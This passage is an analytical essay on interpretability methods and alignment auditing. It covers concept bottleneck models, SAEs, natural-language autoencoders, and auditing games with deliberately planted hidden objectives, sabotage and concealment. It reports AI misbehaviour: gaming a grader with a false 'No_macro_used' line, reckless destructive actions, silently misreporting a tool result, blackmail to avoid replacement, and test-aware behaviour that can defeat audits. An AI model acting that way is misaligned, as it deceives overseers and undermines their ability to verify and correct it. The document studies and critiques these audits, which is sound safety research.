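Perhaps a small error doesn't matter. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts that simple explanations compute something different from the model and sometimes disagree with it, but denies that this stops them from giving real understanding. Scientists use false models all the time. The ideal gas law,

*PV* = *nRT*

relates the pressure *P*, volume *V* and temperature *T* of *n* units of gas, with *R* a constant. It treats gas molecules as if they never interacted. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature the interactions hardly affect the result, and the false assumption tells the reader that they are safe to ignore.

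Fleisher also defends some false assumptions about factors that do make a difference. Vampire bats share food with bats that failed to feed, and biologists explain this with a model in which the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction both affect how real bats evolve. The model leaves them out to make the long-term benefit of sharing visible.

Fleisher's main example from AI is LIME, a popular tool that explains one decision at a time. It makes many altered copies of an input, records how the model classifies each one, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. LIME once showed that a program for telling wolves from huskies relied on snow in the background. The developers learned what they needed to know from the formula, even though it misrepresented how the network worked.

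This defence depends on knowing which falsehoods are harmless. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) describes a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution that assumed nitrogen from roads travelled only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The assumption saved computing time but put too much of the blame on farms. On one influential view of idealisation, a model may distort only what makes no difference to the thing being explained. Sullivan finds that leading explanation methods often fail this standard. Other researchers have manipulated LIME so that its explanations hid the feature that mattered most to a decision.

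Whether a familiar label is accurate enough depends on how it is used. If a feature fires only on plural nouns in algebra, labeling it "plural nouns" does little harm to someone browsing a dictionary of features, but it could badly mislead someone who switches the feature off to change how a model writes about history.

A physicist can add terms to the gas law for the interactions between molecules and see that these terms shrink towards zero. The nearest equivalent for a label is to make it longer and count the remaining mistakes.

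### What another word buys

Gauderis and colleagues make this measurable by adding the length of an explanation to the length of its corrections. In a text of 10,000 tokens, the label from the earlier example caught 90 of the 100 tokens on which a feature fired, but also picked out 495 others. The corrections must specify which of the label's picks were wrong and which tokens it missed.

A word chosen freely from a vocabulary of 10,000 carries log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. Specifying which *k* of *n* tokens are chosen takes log₂ of the number of possible choices, also in bits. Suppose the first label has three words, and a ten-word version of it picks out 100 tokens, 95 of them correctly.

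| Explanation | Bits for the label | Bits for the corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label, just a list of the 100 tokens | 0 | 803 | 803 |
| Three words | 40 | 468 | 508 |
| Ten words | 133 | 86 | 219 |

The seven extra words add 93 bits to the label and shorten the corrections by 382 bits. The saving would be larger for a longer text, because the corrections grow with the text and the label does not. By this measure, a word is worth adding to the label if it shortens the corrections by more than the 13.3 bits it adds.

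If the 100 tokens have no pattern, no label helps. A complete account takes about 803 bits, as much as 60 words can carry, and an equation would need as many bits. A message of *b* bits can distinguish at most 2^*b* behaviours, whatever language it is in. A short explanation of something that has no short description must therefore be inaccurate, but because it is short, not because its words are familiar.

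### Is language too narrow?

By the same arithmetic, three words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form a trillion sequences, which is 40 bits. Picking out one of the 16 million features in the dictionary for GPT-4 takes only 24 bits. Most three-word sequences are nonsense, but even if only one in 10,000 meant something, 100 million would be left, enough to give every feature a different label. Real labels use little of this capacity. In McCann's collection, labels averaging three words supplied only 6.65 bits each.

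However, identifying a feature is easier than describing it. A feature's number also takes only 24 bits, but a reader can't learn anything from it without the dictionary. Specifying a direction across 4,096 neurons from scratch, at 8 bits per neuron, takes 32,768 bits, or about 2,500 words even if each word carries as much information as possible. A useful description instead covers when the feature fires and what it does, and its length depends on how regular the feature is.

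English could therefore provide far better labels than most features have now. The habit of writing only three or four words limits labels more than the language does. A longer label can still be inaccurate, though, because someone has to find the right words. NLA descriptions, for example, run to several sentences and get many details wrong.

### Networks that have to use the words

Some researchers avoid the search for words by fixing the vocabulary before training. Koh and co-workers introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020, and Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, summarise the design:

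input → scores for named concepts → answer

The first part of the network learns to predict each concept from examples that people have labelled. The second part, originally a weighted sum, computes the answer from the concept scores alone. A concept probe, by contrast, reads a score from a network that may never use it. Errors can still arise because the list of concepts may lack something the task needs, or because a score may contain information beyond the concept it is named for.

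The second of these is called leakage. Suppose the shop rebuilds its network around one concept, "wants a refund", scored from 0 to 1. Its past staff sent refund forms automatically only to French customers, and the new network learns from their decisions. It could learn these scores:

| Customer | Score for "wants a refund" | 20 × score − 19 | Form sent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, wants a refund | 1.0 | 1 | Yes |
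| English, wants a refund | 0.9 | −1 | No |
| No refund wanted | 0 | −19 | No |

The network uses the difference between 1.0 and 0.9 to identify the language the customer wrote in. Both values look like a clear yes, so the owner would think that the network had used only the request.

Training can encourage this. In a common version, the loss is

loss = (error in the answers) + λ × (error in the concept scores)

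A score of 0.9 instead of 1 adds only 0.01 × λ to the loss for each English refund request, and it lets the network get all the answers right. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would stop the leak, but the network could then no longer copy the staff's decisions. So a concept bottleneck model may keep its accuracy partly by using information that its concept names leave out. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) cites several attempts to trace such concepts back to the image, which suggested that the concepts may not be faithful.

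### When a missing concept distorts the others

A concept missing from the list can also damage the concepts that are on it. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues illustrate this in *Concept frustration* (2026) with a traveller who thinks the Earth is flat and describes every place by its distances from the North and South Poles. The traveller expects that moving towards one pole means moving away from the other, but diving into the ocean brings both poles closer. This makes no sense until the traveller adds a third concept, depth.

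They look for such gaps by comparing two named concepts, *r* and *l*, with a direction *j* that a sparse autoencoder has found. Write *Z* for the similarity between the two named concepts and *S* for the similarity between a named concept and the new direction. The three are frustrated if

sign(*Z*ᵣₗ) ≠ sign(*S*ᵣⱼ × *S*ₗⱼ)

For example, if the named concepts oppose each other, the new direction should agree with one and oppose the other. Frustration means it agrees with both or opposes both. The similarities include only what affects an ordinary classifier's prediction. The problem did not show up in the plain angles between the directions.

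Under simplifying assumptions, Parisini and colleagues also derive the best accuracy that named concepts allow in a yes-or-no task:

accuracy = ½ + (1/π) × arctan √(*A*/*B*)

where *A* is the variation in the outcome that the named concepts can predict and *B* is the rest. As an invented example, let an outcome be the sum of one named concept, one hidden concept and some noise, with *B* equal to 1 throughout.

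| Hidden concept | *A* | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tends to rise with the named one | 2.25 | 81% |
| Unrelated to the named one | 1 | 75% |
| Tends to fall as the named one rises | 0.25 | 65% |

In 600 simulated datasets, concept bottleneck models were significantly less accurate when the hidden concepts clashed with the named ones than when they reinforced them. An ordinary classifier did equally well in both cases, so the task was no harder. The clash also made the named concepts' scores less accurate. These datasets follow the same assumptions as the formula, so they do not show how large the loss would be in practice.

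Parisini and colleagues then tried two real tasks. To detect sarcasm in 28,000 headlines, they started with positive and negative sentiment, then added its intensity. To tell gulls from terns, they started with white upperparts and a gull-like shape, then added a solid wing pattern. The third concept reduced frustration in both tasks, though the evidence is modest (*p* = 0.049 for each). This test measured how the concepts fit together rather than accuracy.

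All of the missing concepts have plain names, including depth. In these examples, familiar vocabulary was adequate but the chosen list was too short.

### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

No short list of concepts could cover everything a language model writes about, so Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs built a long one for their model Steerling-8B. They collected hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents and merged them into over 33,000 concepts. They then trained a program to label text with these concepts, and it labelled more than a trillion tokens.

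The concepts form a layer between the main body of the network and its last step, which scores possible words. Each word's score is exactly the sum of contributions from the layer. Since even 33,000 concepts leave things out, the design also has an unnamed part. In an invented example, the word "dose" might get 2.0 from "medicine", 0.7 from "instructions" and 1.3 from the unnamed part. These add up to exactly 4.0, but about a third of that score comes from the unnamed part.

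To measure how the concept layer affects performance, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied on them more. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That gap reflects less training as well as the concept layer, so the comparison of models with and without the layer is better evidence of its effect.

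The results are strong evidence that a language model can use named concepts without losing much ability. They are weaker evidence that the explanations are accurate. The exact sum covers only the step from concepts to words, and how the rest of the network detects that "medicine" is present is as hard to explain as in any other model. The names are only as reliable as the program that assigned them, and a concept's strength can still leak other information.

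### Exact sums and added names

FaCT, a method from Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, makes more of the network explainable but names the concepts only at the end. They start with an image classifier whose layers are designed so that its outputs split exactly into contributions from its inputs. They then insert a sparse autoencoder and have the later layers use its reconstruction instead of the original activation, so reconstruction error no longer makes the explanation less accurate. Every class score is an exact sum over concepts, and every concept's activation is an exact sum over pixels. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, fell by less than 3%.

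The concepts have no names, so Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tried adding some with an existing labelling tool. They used it on six concepts from a basketball photograph that the network had mistaken for volleyball. The labels "balls" and "jerseys" fit their concepts well. But the tool gave the label "rugby" to a concept that the researchers describe as a person with a shirt, and "flexible" to one for limbs. Two of the six names were poor, even though the decomposition was exact and the words were familiar. The researchers' own descriptions use equally ordinary words, so the fault was in the labelling tool.

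### Starting from the names

Changing a network to make it explainable doesn't help people who want to understand one already in use. FACE, from Bhusal and colleagues, leaves the classifier alone. It looks for visual concepts as CRAFT does, but adds a penalty whenever its reconstruction of the activations changes the classifier's predictions:

loss = ½‖*A* − *UW*ᵀ‖² + λ · KL(original predictions, predictions from *UW*ᵀ)

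Here *A* holds the activations for many images, *W* holds the directions of the concepts, and *U* records how strongly each concept appears in each image. KL measures how much the two sets of predictions differ. For pictures of rabbits, CRAFT's most important concept was the head, which is what most people would look at, while FACE's was the fur on the body. Bhusal and colleagues take this as a warning against assuming that networks rely on the parts people find natural. The more intuitive explanation was less faithful here, but "fur" is no harder to understand than "head".

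FACE's concepts still need someone to name them. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, reverse the order:

1. A language model lists 25 visual concepts for a class, such as "pointy ears" for cats.
2. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, scores how well each concept fits each part of each image.
3. The program keeps these scores fixed as *U* and learns only the directions *W*.

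Each direction therefore has a name before the program finds it. To test the result, the researchers removed the most important concepts first and measured how quickly the classifier failed. A higher deletion score means the classifier depended more on those concepts.

| Images | Named concepts | FACE, unnamed concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 0.902 | 0.939 |
| Scenes | 0.880 | 0.919 |
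| Retinas | 0.954 | 0.863 |

The named concepts scored about four points lower on ordinary pictures but higher on medical ones. Akash and colleagues suggest that signs of eye disease occupy small, distinct regions that match medical terms well. When they let the program learn *U* without names, the ImageNet score fell to 0.507. Names can therefore help a simple method find directions that matter, although FACE does as well or better on ordinary pictures by checking predictions instead.

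A high deletion score shows that the classifier depends on a direction, but not that "pointy ears" is the right name for it. CLIP may have attached the name to the wrong direction, and the program estimates each concept's strength in a new image from the activations alone. The names would still have to pass a test of precision and recall.

### Brevity and the reader

Akash and colleagues also varied the number of named concepts on ImageNet.

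| Named concepts per class | Deletion score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.860 |
| 25 | 0.902 |
| 50 | 0.953 |
| 100 | 0.956 |

With 50 names, the score passes the 0.939 that FACE reached with 25 unnamed concepts. The comparison isn't equal, but it suggests that much of the apparent drop in score from using familiar words came from using so few of them.

Adding words to an explanation doesn't help a reader who can't take them in. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle only about seven items at once, and at ten concepts the score is clearly lower. The limit varies between readers. An eye specialist already knows the signs of each disease by name, so a specialist learns more from a short list than a patient does.

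An explanation must lose some accuracy when no complete description of a behaviour is short enough for its reader, and an equation of the same length would lose as much. Nobody knows how much of a large language model's behaviour is like this. Many of the errors measured so far have other causes, such as labels written from only the strongest examples, or lists that omit an ordinary concept. Better methods could reduce those errors without using less familiar words.

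## Which explanations can a safety audit rely on?

Some readers of an explanation have to decide whether a model is safe to release. Researchers help them by carrying out alignment audits, which are systematic searches for unwanted tendencies such as flattering users or pursuing a hidden goal. An auditor may want to show that a model has a particular flaw, find the cause of an odd behaviour, or show that a flaw is absent.

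### What a mistake costs

An auditor's claims need different amounts of evidence because errors in them do different amounts of harm. If an auditor wrongly reports a flaw, colleagues try to reproduce it, fail, and lose some time. A tip that is right one time in ten is still useful if it takes an hour to check. Naming the wrong cause does more harm, since the developer may fix the wrong thing and leave the flaw in place. Missing a flaw does the most harm when the audit is meant to clear a model for release, because afterwards people have little reason to keep looking.

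An explanation that is often wrong can still help auditors find flaws, as long as someone checks it by other means. To show that a flaw is absent, auditors need to know how often their method finds flaws that are present. Researchers estimate this by testing the method on model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given a flaw.

### A model with a hidden objective

Sam Marks and co-workers created the best-known of these tests in 2025, for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the model, a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku, acquired its flaw:

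1. It learned from documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor.
2. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

To win, the auditor has to do more than notice an odd habit, such as the model putting chocolate in every recipe. The auditor has to discover that the model has learned that its odd habits exploit errors in reward models.

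*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams succeeded. People can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues therefore built an AI agent that could play repeatedly, described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). The agent won 13% of the time and often fixated on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the win rate to 42%. These figures may overstate the agent's ability, because the researchers also used the game to develop it.

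The agents' wins depended on interpretability tools and on a search engine for the training data. An SAE helped only if its training text included the documents about the invented study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that such an SAE may just be a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. Those documents might be very rare in a real model's training data, or absent.

They therefore repeated the game with an SAE and an NLA that they had trained only on generic text. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no information about the game. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents won 12% to 15% of the time with the NLA and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions of the reply, and found one that attributed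 the chocolate to known biases of reward models. The SAE did not reliably help. It had features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

Prose worked well here because the root cause was a relation between several concepts, which a sentence can express more easily than a list of features. But the result depended heavily on the layer. The researchers read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained at the usual depth, two-thirds of the way through, often mentioned particular habits but never reward models. An auditor with a new model would have no earlier study to guide the choice of layer.

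The researchers also changed the grading rubric from the earlier agent study. They thought it gave too little credit to reports whose evidence came from the model's internals, so they added a clause crediting such evidence. Two of them marked 22 reports by hand, adjusted the rubric until the automatic grader agreed with them, and then froze it. The change is defensible, since a correct answer shouldn't have to rest on one kind of evidence, but it favours the tool they were testing. Because both the rubric and the auditing model were different, the 12% to 15% can't be compared with the earlier agent's 13%.

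The NLA also started as a copy of the flawed model, so its weights already contained the invented study. The same would be true of an NLA for a real model. This doesn't affect who wins the game, but it leaves open whether a description came from the activation or from the verbalizer's own weights.

The NLA did not help agents find significantly more of the odd habits. It also did not help agents that could search the text from the first stage of training, because those agents found the Oxford study almost immediately.

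### Fifty-six models with planted flaws

Results from one model may not carry over to others. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess.

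An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool. It could always chat with the model, and it ended every run with ten guesses.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| Having the model continue plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the model's reply begins, with the same help | 51.6% |
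| No added tool | 35.5% |
| Conversations recorded by an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools uses the network's internals. Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. They lowered it by about 3.5 points on models with the stronger training.

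One of the easier models was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 with an SAE. It did better with tools that produced sentences, succeeding in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with each of two prompting tools.

A correct clue did not always lead the agents to the flaw. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave only the answers the tests expected. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents went on asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty made them admit to flaws they did not have, and the agents wasted time following up on these false clues.

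The scoring does not penalise such false alarms, because a run succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right. This scoring suits a search for flaws that someone will check later, but it does not show how often an agent would report a flaw in a sound model. The comparison did not include NLAs. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that flaws planted by narrow training may be easier to find than flaws that arise on their own.

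When a flaw shows in a model's behaviour, that behaviour is the most convincing evidence of it. An auditor who suspects that a model is biased against AI regulation can test this directly by asking it about several laws. An explanation of the model's internals therefore only has to suggest the right question, which it can do even if many of its details are wrong.

### Why did the model answer in Russian?

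Behaviour is less helpful for finding causes, because different causes can lead to the same behaviour. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, so that word was not the cause.

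They then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each one, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned another foreign language. The model seemed fixated on the user's "real" language, so the researchers suspected that some training examples paired a message translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They later found such examples.

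The NLA only had to suggest where to look, and the documents are evidence independent of it. Retraining the model without those documents would test more directly whether they caused the switching.

In another case, the auditors gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and rigged its calculation tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and had relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91" that was active while the model was reading the problem outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" from the tool's result.

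The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the result. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. The graph is good evidence of where 491 came from, but it does not test the researchers' conclusion, because features for a number's last digits don't show what the model intended.

Claims about motives often go untested. While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic told it to complete a task without macros (stored sequences of commands). The model used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. Anyone who reads the script can see that the line is false. The NLA's descriptions also presented the line as a trick to mislead a grader, which is plausible but much harder to check.

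Anthropic makes a similar claim in the Claude Mythos 5 system card, the report it published about the new model. The model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware that these actions are transgressive. Anthropic inferred this awareness from the model's internals, whereas the actions themselves are on record.

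### Does a model know that it is being tested?

Auditors have a particular reason to care about one kind of awareness. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its good behaviour shows little about what it will do in ordinary use. Models sometimes state this suspicion openly, but they could also have it without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured such unspoken awareness in Opus 4.6 as follows:

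1. Choose 50 random tokens from the model's replies in a conversation.
2. Have the NLA describe the activation at each one.
3. Have another model judge whether each description refers to being tested. On 186 descriptions, it agreed with human graders 97% of the time.
4. Count the conversation as "aware" if any of the 50 descriptions does.

Anthropic reports that, by this measure, Opus 4.6 was aware in 16% of conversations in a test of destructive coding, although it never said so. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% in real conversations on Claude's website.

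Nobody can directly observe whether the model believes it is being tested, so the researchers changed conditions in three ways that should affect that belief and checked whether the measure changed too.

| Change | Expected effect on the measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare tests with real use | Higher in tests | Above 5% on 10 of 16 tests; 4% in the company's own coding sessions and under 1% in ordinary conversations |
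| Steer activations towards or away from a direction for being tested | Up or down | As expected on all six tests |
| Rewrite test prompts to be more realistic | Lower | Equal or lower on all eleven tests, though several differences could be noise |

These results show that the NLA detects something real that differs between tests and ordinary use. But in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld point out that this something need not be a belief. A state that represents how artificial a prompt is, or how closely its format resembles a benchmark's, would respond the same way to all these changes.

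Some of the descriptions counted as aware fit this reading, such as "Consistent with swebench task format". A programmer can recognise a well-known practice problem without believing anyone is testing them.

The steering result has another weakness. The researchers found the direction by comparing a prompt that said the model was undergoing testing with a similar one that did not. Adding this direction puts information about testing into the activation, so we would expect the NLA to mention tests. Steering away from the direction is better evidence, because it lowered the measure without anyone first adding information about testing. Even so, the direction could represent "this looks like a test" rather than "I am being tested".

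The percentages also depend on how many tokens are read. If each description independently had a 0.6% chance of mentioning a test, about 26% of conversations would have at least one mention in 50 descriptions. Reading 100 tokens instead of 50 would raise this to 45%, with no change in the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that their rule is arbitrary, and recommend using the measure to compare conditions rather than to estimate how strongly a model believes something.

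### Awareness that changes behaviour

An auditor can leave the question of belief open and ask whether the state makes the model behave better in tests. The latest system cards come closer to answering this question. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each conversation from the audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that evidence from the model's internals connects awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made.

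| Model | Conversations scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. This is a serious gap. If awareness affected the wording of a reply in most of the 43%, the audit would still be a good guide to ordinary use. If it stopped the model from doing something harmful in even a few of them, the audit would be misleading.

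The score also depends on a judge's reading of the evidence. A direct test would suppress the state, run the same scenarios again and count how often the model misbehaves. Auditors can do this. They steered Opus 4.6 away from awareness in nine alignment tests, and Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview has a section on inhibiting the model's representations of being tested. The test would need random directions for comparison, as in amnesic probing.

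### Clearing a model

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on whether audits miss flaws. The team trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and prepared two benign versions. An automated tester produced about 2,100 conversations for the audit. A researcher who did not know which models were which then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

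The researcher identified all five models correctly and was more than 97% confident about each saboteur. The benign models raised some false alarms, including a misleading report that one of them wrote when it was supposed to be monitoring another AI, but the researcher put the chance of sabotage below 50% for both. The automated summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. Individual conversations contained clear examples for the other two, but these were lost among thousands of other conversations. A plain-English summary can therefore miss a flaw that appears in the evidence it summarizes.

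The saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did, so this was an easy test. Detection rates in harder games are much lower, which limits what a clean result can prove. Suppose one model in ten has a certain flaw. An audit detects the flaw with probability *d* and never accuses a sound model. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model has the flaw anyway is

0.1 × (1 − *d*) / (1 − 0.1 × *d*)

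| Audit | Detection rate | Chance of the flaw after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | 0% | 10% |
| Agent with an NLA, hidden-objective game | 15% | 8.6% |
| Combined agents, earlier version of the game | 42% | 6.1% |
| Best tool in AuditBench | 58% | 4.5% |
| Human teams, three wins out of four | 75% | 2.7% |
| Invented near-perfect audit | 99% | 0.1% |

A tool that finds the hidden objective 15% of the time is a useful advance for someone looking for problems, but its failure to find any is almost no evidence that there are none. These rates also come from different auditing games with planted flaws, so they could be better or worse for a real model.

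Repeating an audit helps less than it would if the runs were independent, because runs of the same tool tend to fail together. Ten independent runs of a tool with a 15% detection rate would succeed at least once in 80% of cases. In AuditBench, the agent, by chatting alone, identified models that cared unusually strongly about animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but models that deferred to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. An NLA trained on the wrong layer could fail every time.

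Developers therefore combine several kinds of evidence. The *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company does not know about. The argument draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of the training processes, and an alignment assessment. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they can support "very unlikely" if they would fail for different reasons. Models that recognise tests could weaken more than one kind of evidence at once, and the report lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

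Behaviour can also change an earlier judgement. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents involving models in cybersecurity evaluations.

Only a proof can rule out a flaw on inputs that nobody has tried. Compact proofs can do this for some small networks, but nobody can yet attempt to prove that a large language model never sabotages its developer, because that property has no mathematical definition.

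### Matching the explanation to the claim

The best explanation depends on the claim an auditor wants to make. In this table, "support" means the most useful starting point, not sufficient evidence.

| Claim | Best support | Check it needs | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known flaw, such as lying, is present in this reply | Concept probe | Error rates on new data, with the flaw separated from what usually accompanies it | That the probe recognises other forms of the flaw |
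| The model has a flaw nobody has named | Prompting tools first, then oracle or NLA descriptions and SAE features as leads | Reproduce the behaviour in new conversations | How common it is and why it happens |
| A certain internal step produced this answer | Attribution graph, perhaps after a hint from an NLA | Change that step in the original model and predict the new answer | That other answers come about in the same way |
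| Certain training data caused the behaviour | NLA descriptions and a search of the data | Find the data, then retrain without them | That no other data contributed |
| The model treats a situation as a test | NLA descriptions, compared between conditions | Suppress the state and see whether behaviour changes | That the state is a belief |
| A flaw is absent | Compact proof, for small networks only; otherwise several different audits | Measured detection rates on realistic planted flaws | That there is no flaw unlike the planted ones |

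Probes suit the first claim because their error rates can be measured, although the deception probes show that those rates may not hold on new data. Prose suits claims about unknown flaws and causes because it can suggest something nobody thought to ask about. None of the readable explanations can show that a large model is safe.

### Testimony and silence

People often act on audits they did not carry out. Šekrst and Geld warn that a regulator may mistake a description for testimony, and may also treat the lack of a description as exoneration.

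News coverage makes the first mistake more likely. Šekrst and Geld cite one outlet that described converting AI thoughts into language and another that announced an exposed "inner monologue". Even accurate figures can mislead. Anthropic says in its announcement that, on 26% of SWE-bench problems, NLAs indicate that Claude is aware of being evaluated. The announcement omits the technical paper's warning that such a percentage does not measure how often the model believes it is being evaluated.

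Omissions in an explanation are easier to misread than claims because they give the reader nothing to check. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement, Opus 4.6 sometimes said that it suspected a test. The NLA measure detected this awareness less often than the model stated it, because the measure used only 50 tokens from replies of several thousand and usually missed the relevant passage. Even the descriptions of tokens near that passage did not mention the suspicion. Since an NLA can miss a suspicion that the model has written down, the lack of any mention in its descriptions is only weak evidence that the model has no unwritten suspicion.

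A description can also omit something because the auditors read the wrong layer, or because the model can't express in words everything it represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that a model might have a hidden trigger that other methods can detect but the model cannot describe.

Reports by outside assessors raise a similar problem. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, summarised its pre-release tests of Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research. METR relied on some information from Anthropic and on ordinary access through the company's programming interface, which lets an assessor send messages and read replies but not inspect activations. METR also states that Anthropic could review and edit its draft. A reader who sees "independent evaluation" might assume that someone outside the company had looked for hidden goals, which METR does not claim.

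Šekrst and Geld propose rules for using NLA descriptions as evidence. Auditors would split each description into two fields, one identifying a state and the other describing what the state does. The second would count only as a hypothesis until someone had changed the state and checked the effect on the model's behaviour. Reports would also include the rate of false claims about the input text, as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims about the model's reasoning.

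The first two rules are sensible and take fairly little work to follow, because auditors can test a clause by editing it and steering the model, as in the experiments with rhymes and rewards. The third rests on a guess. Claims about reasoning are harder to check than claims about the text, but nobody knows whether they are wrong more often, so the figure could be too high or too low. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. A regulator who receives a fluent description can at least ask which layer and which tokens the auditors read, and what the model did when they changed the state being described.
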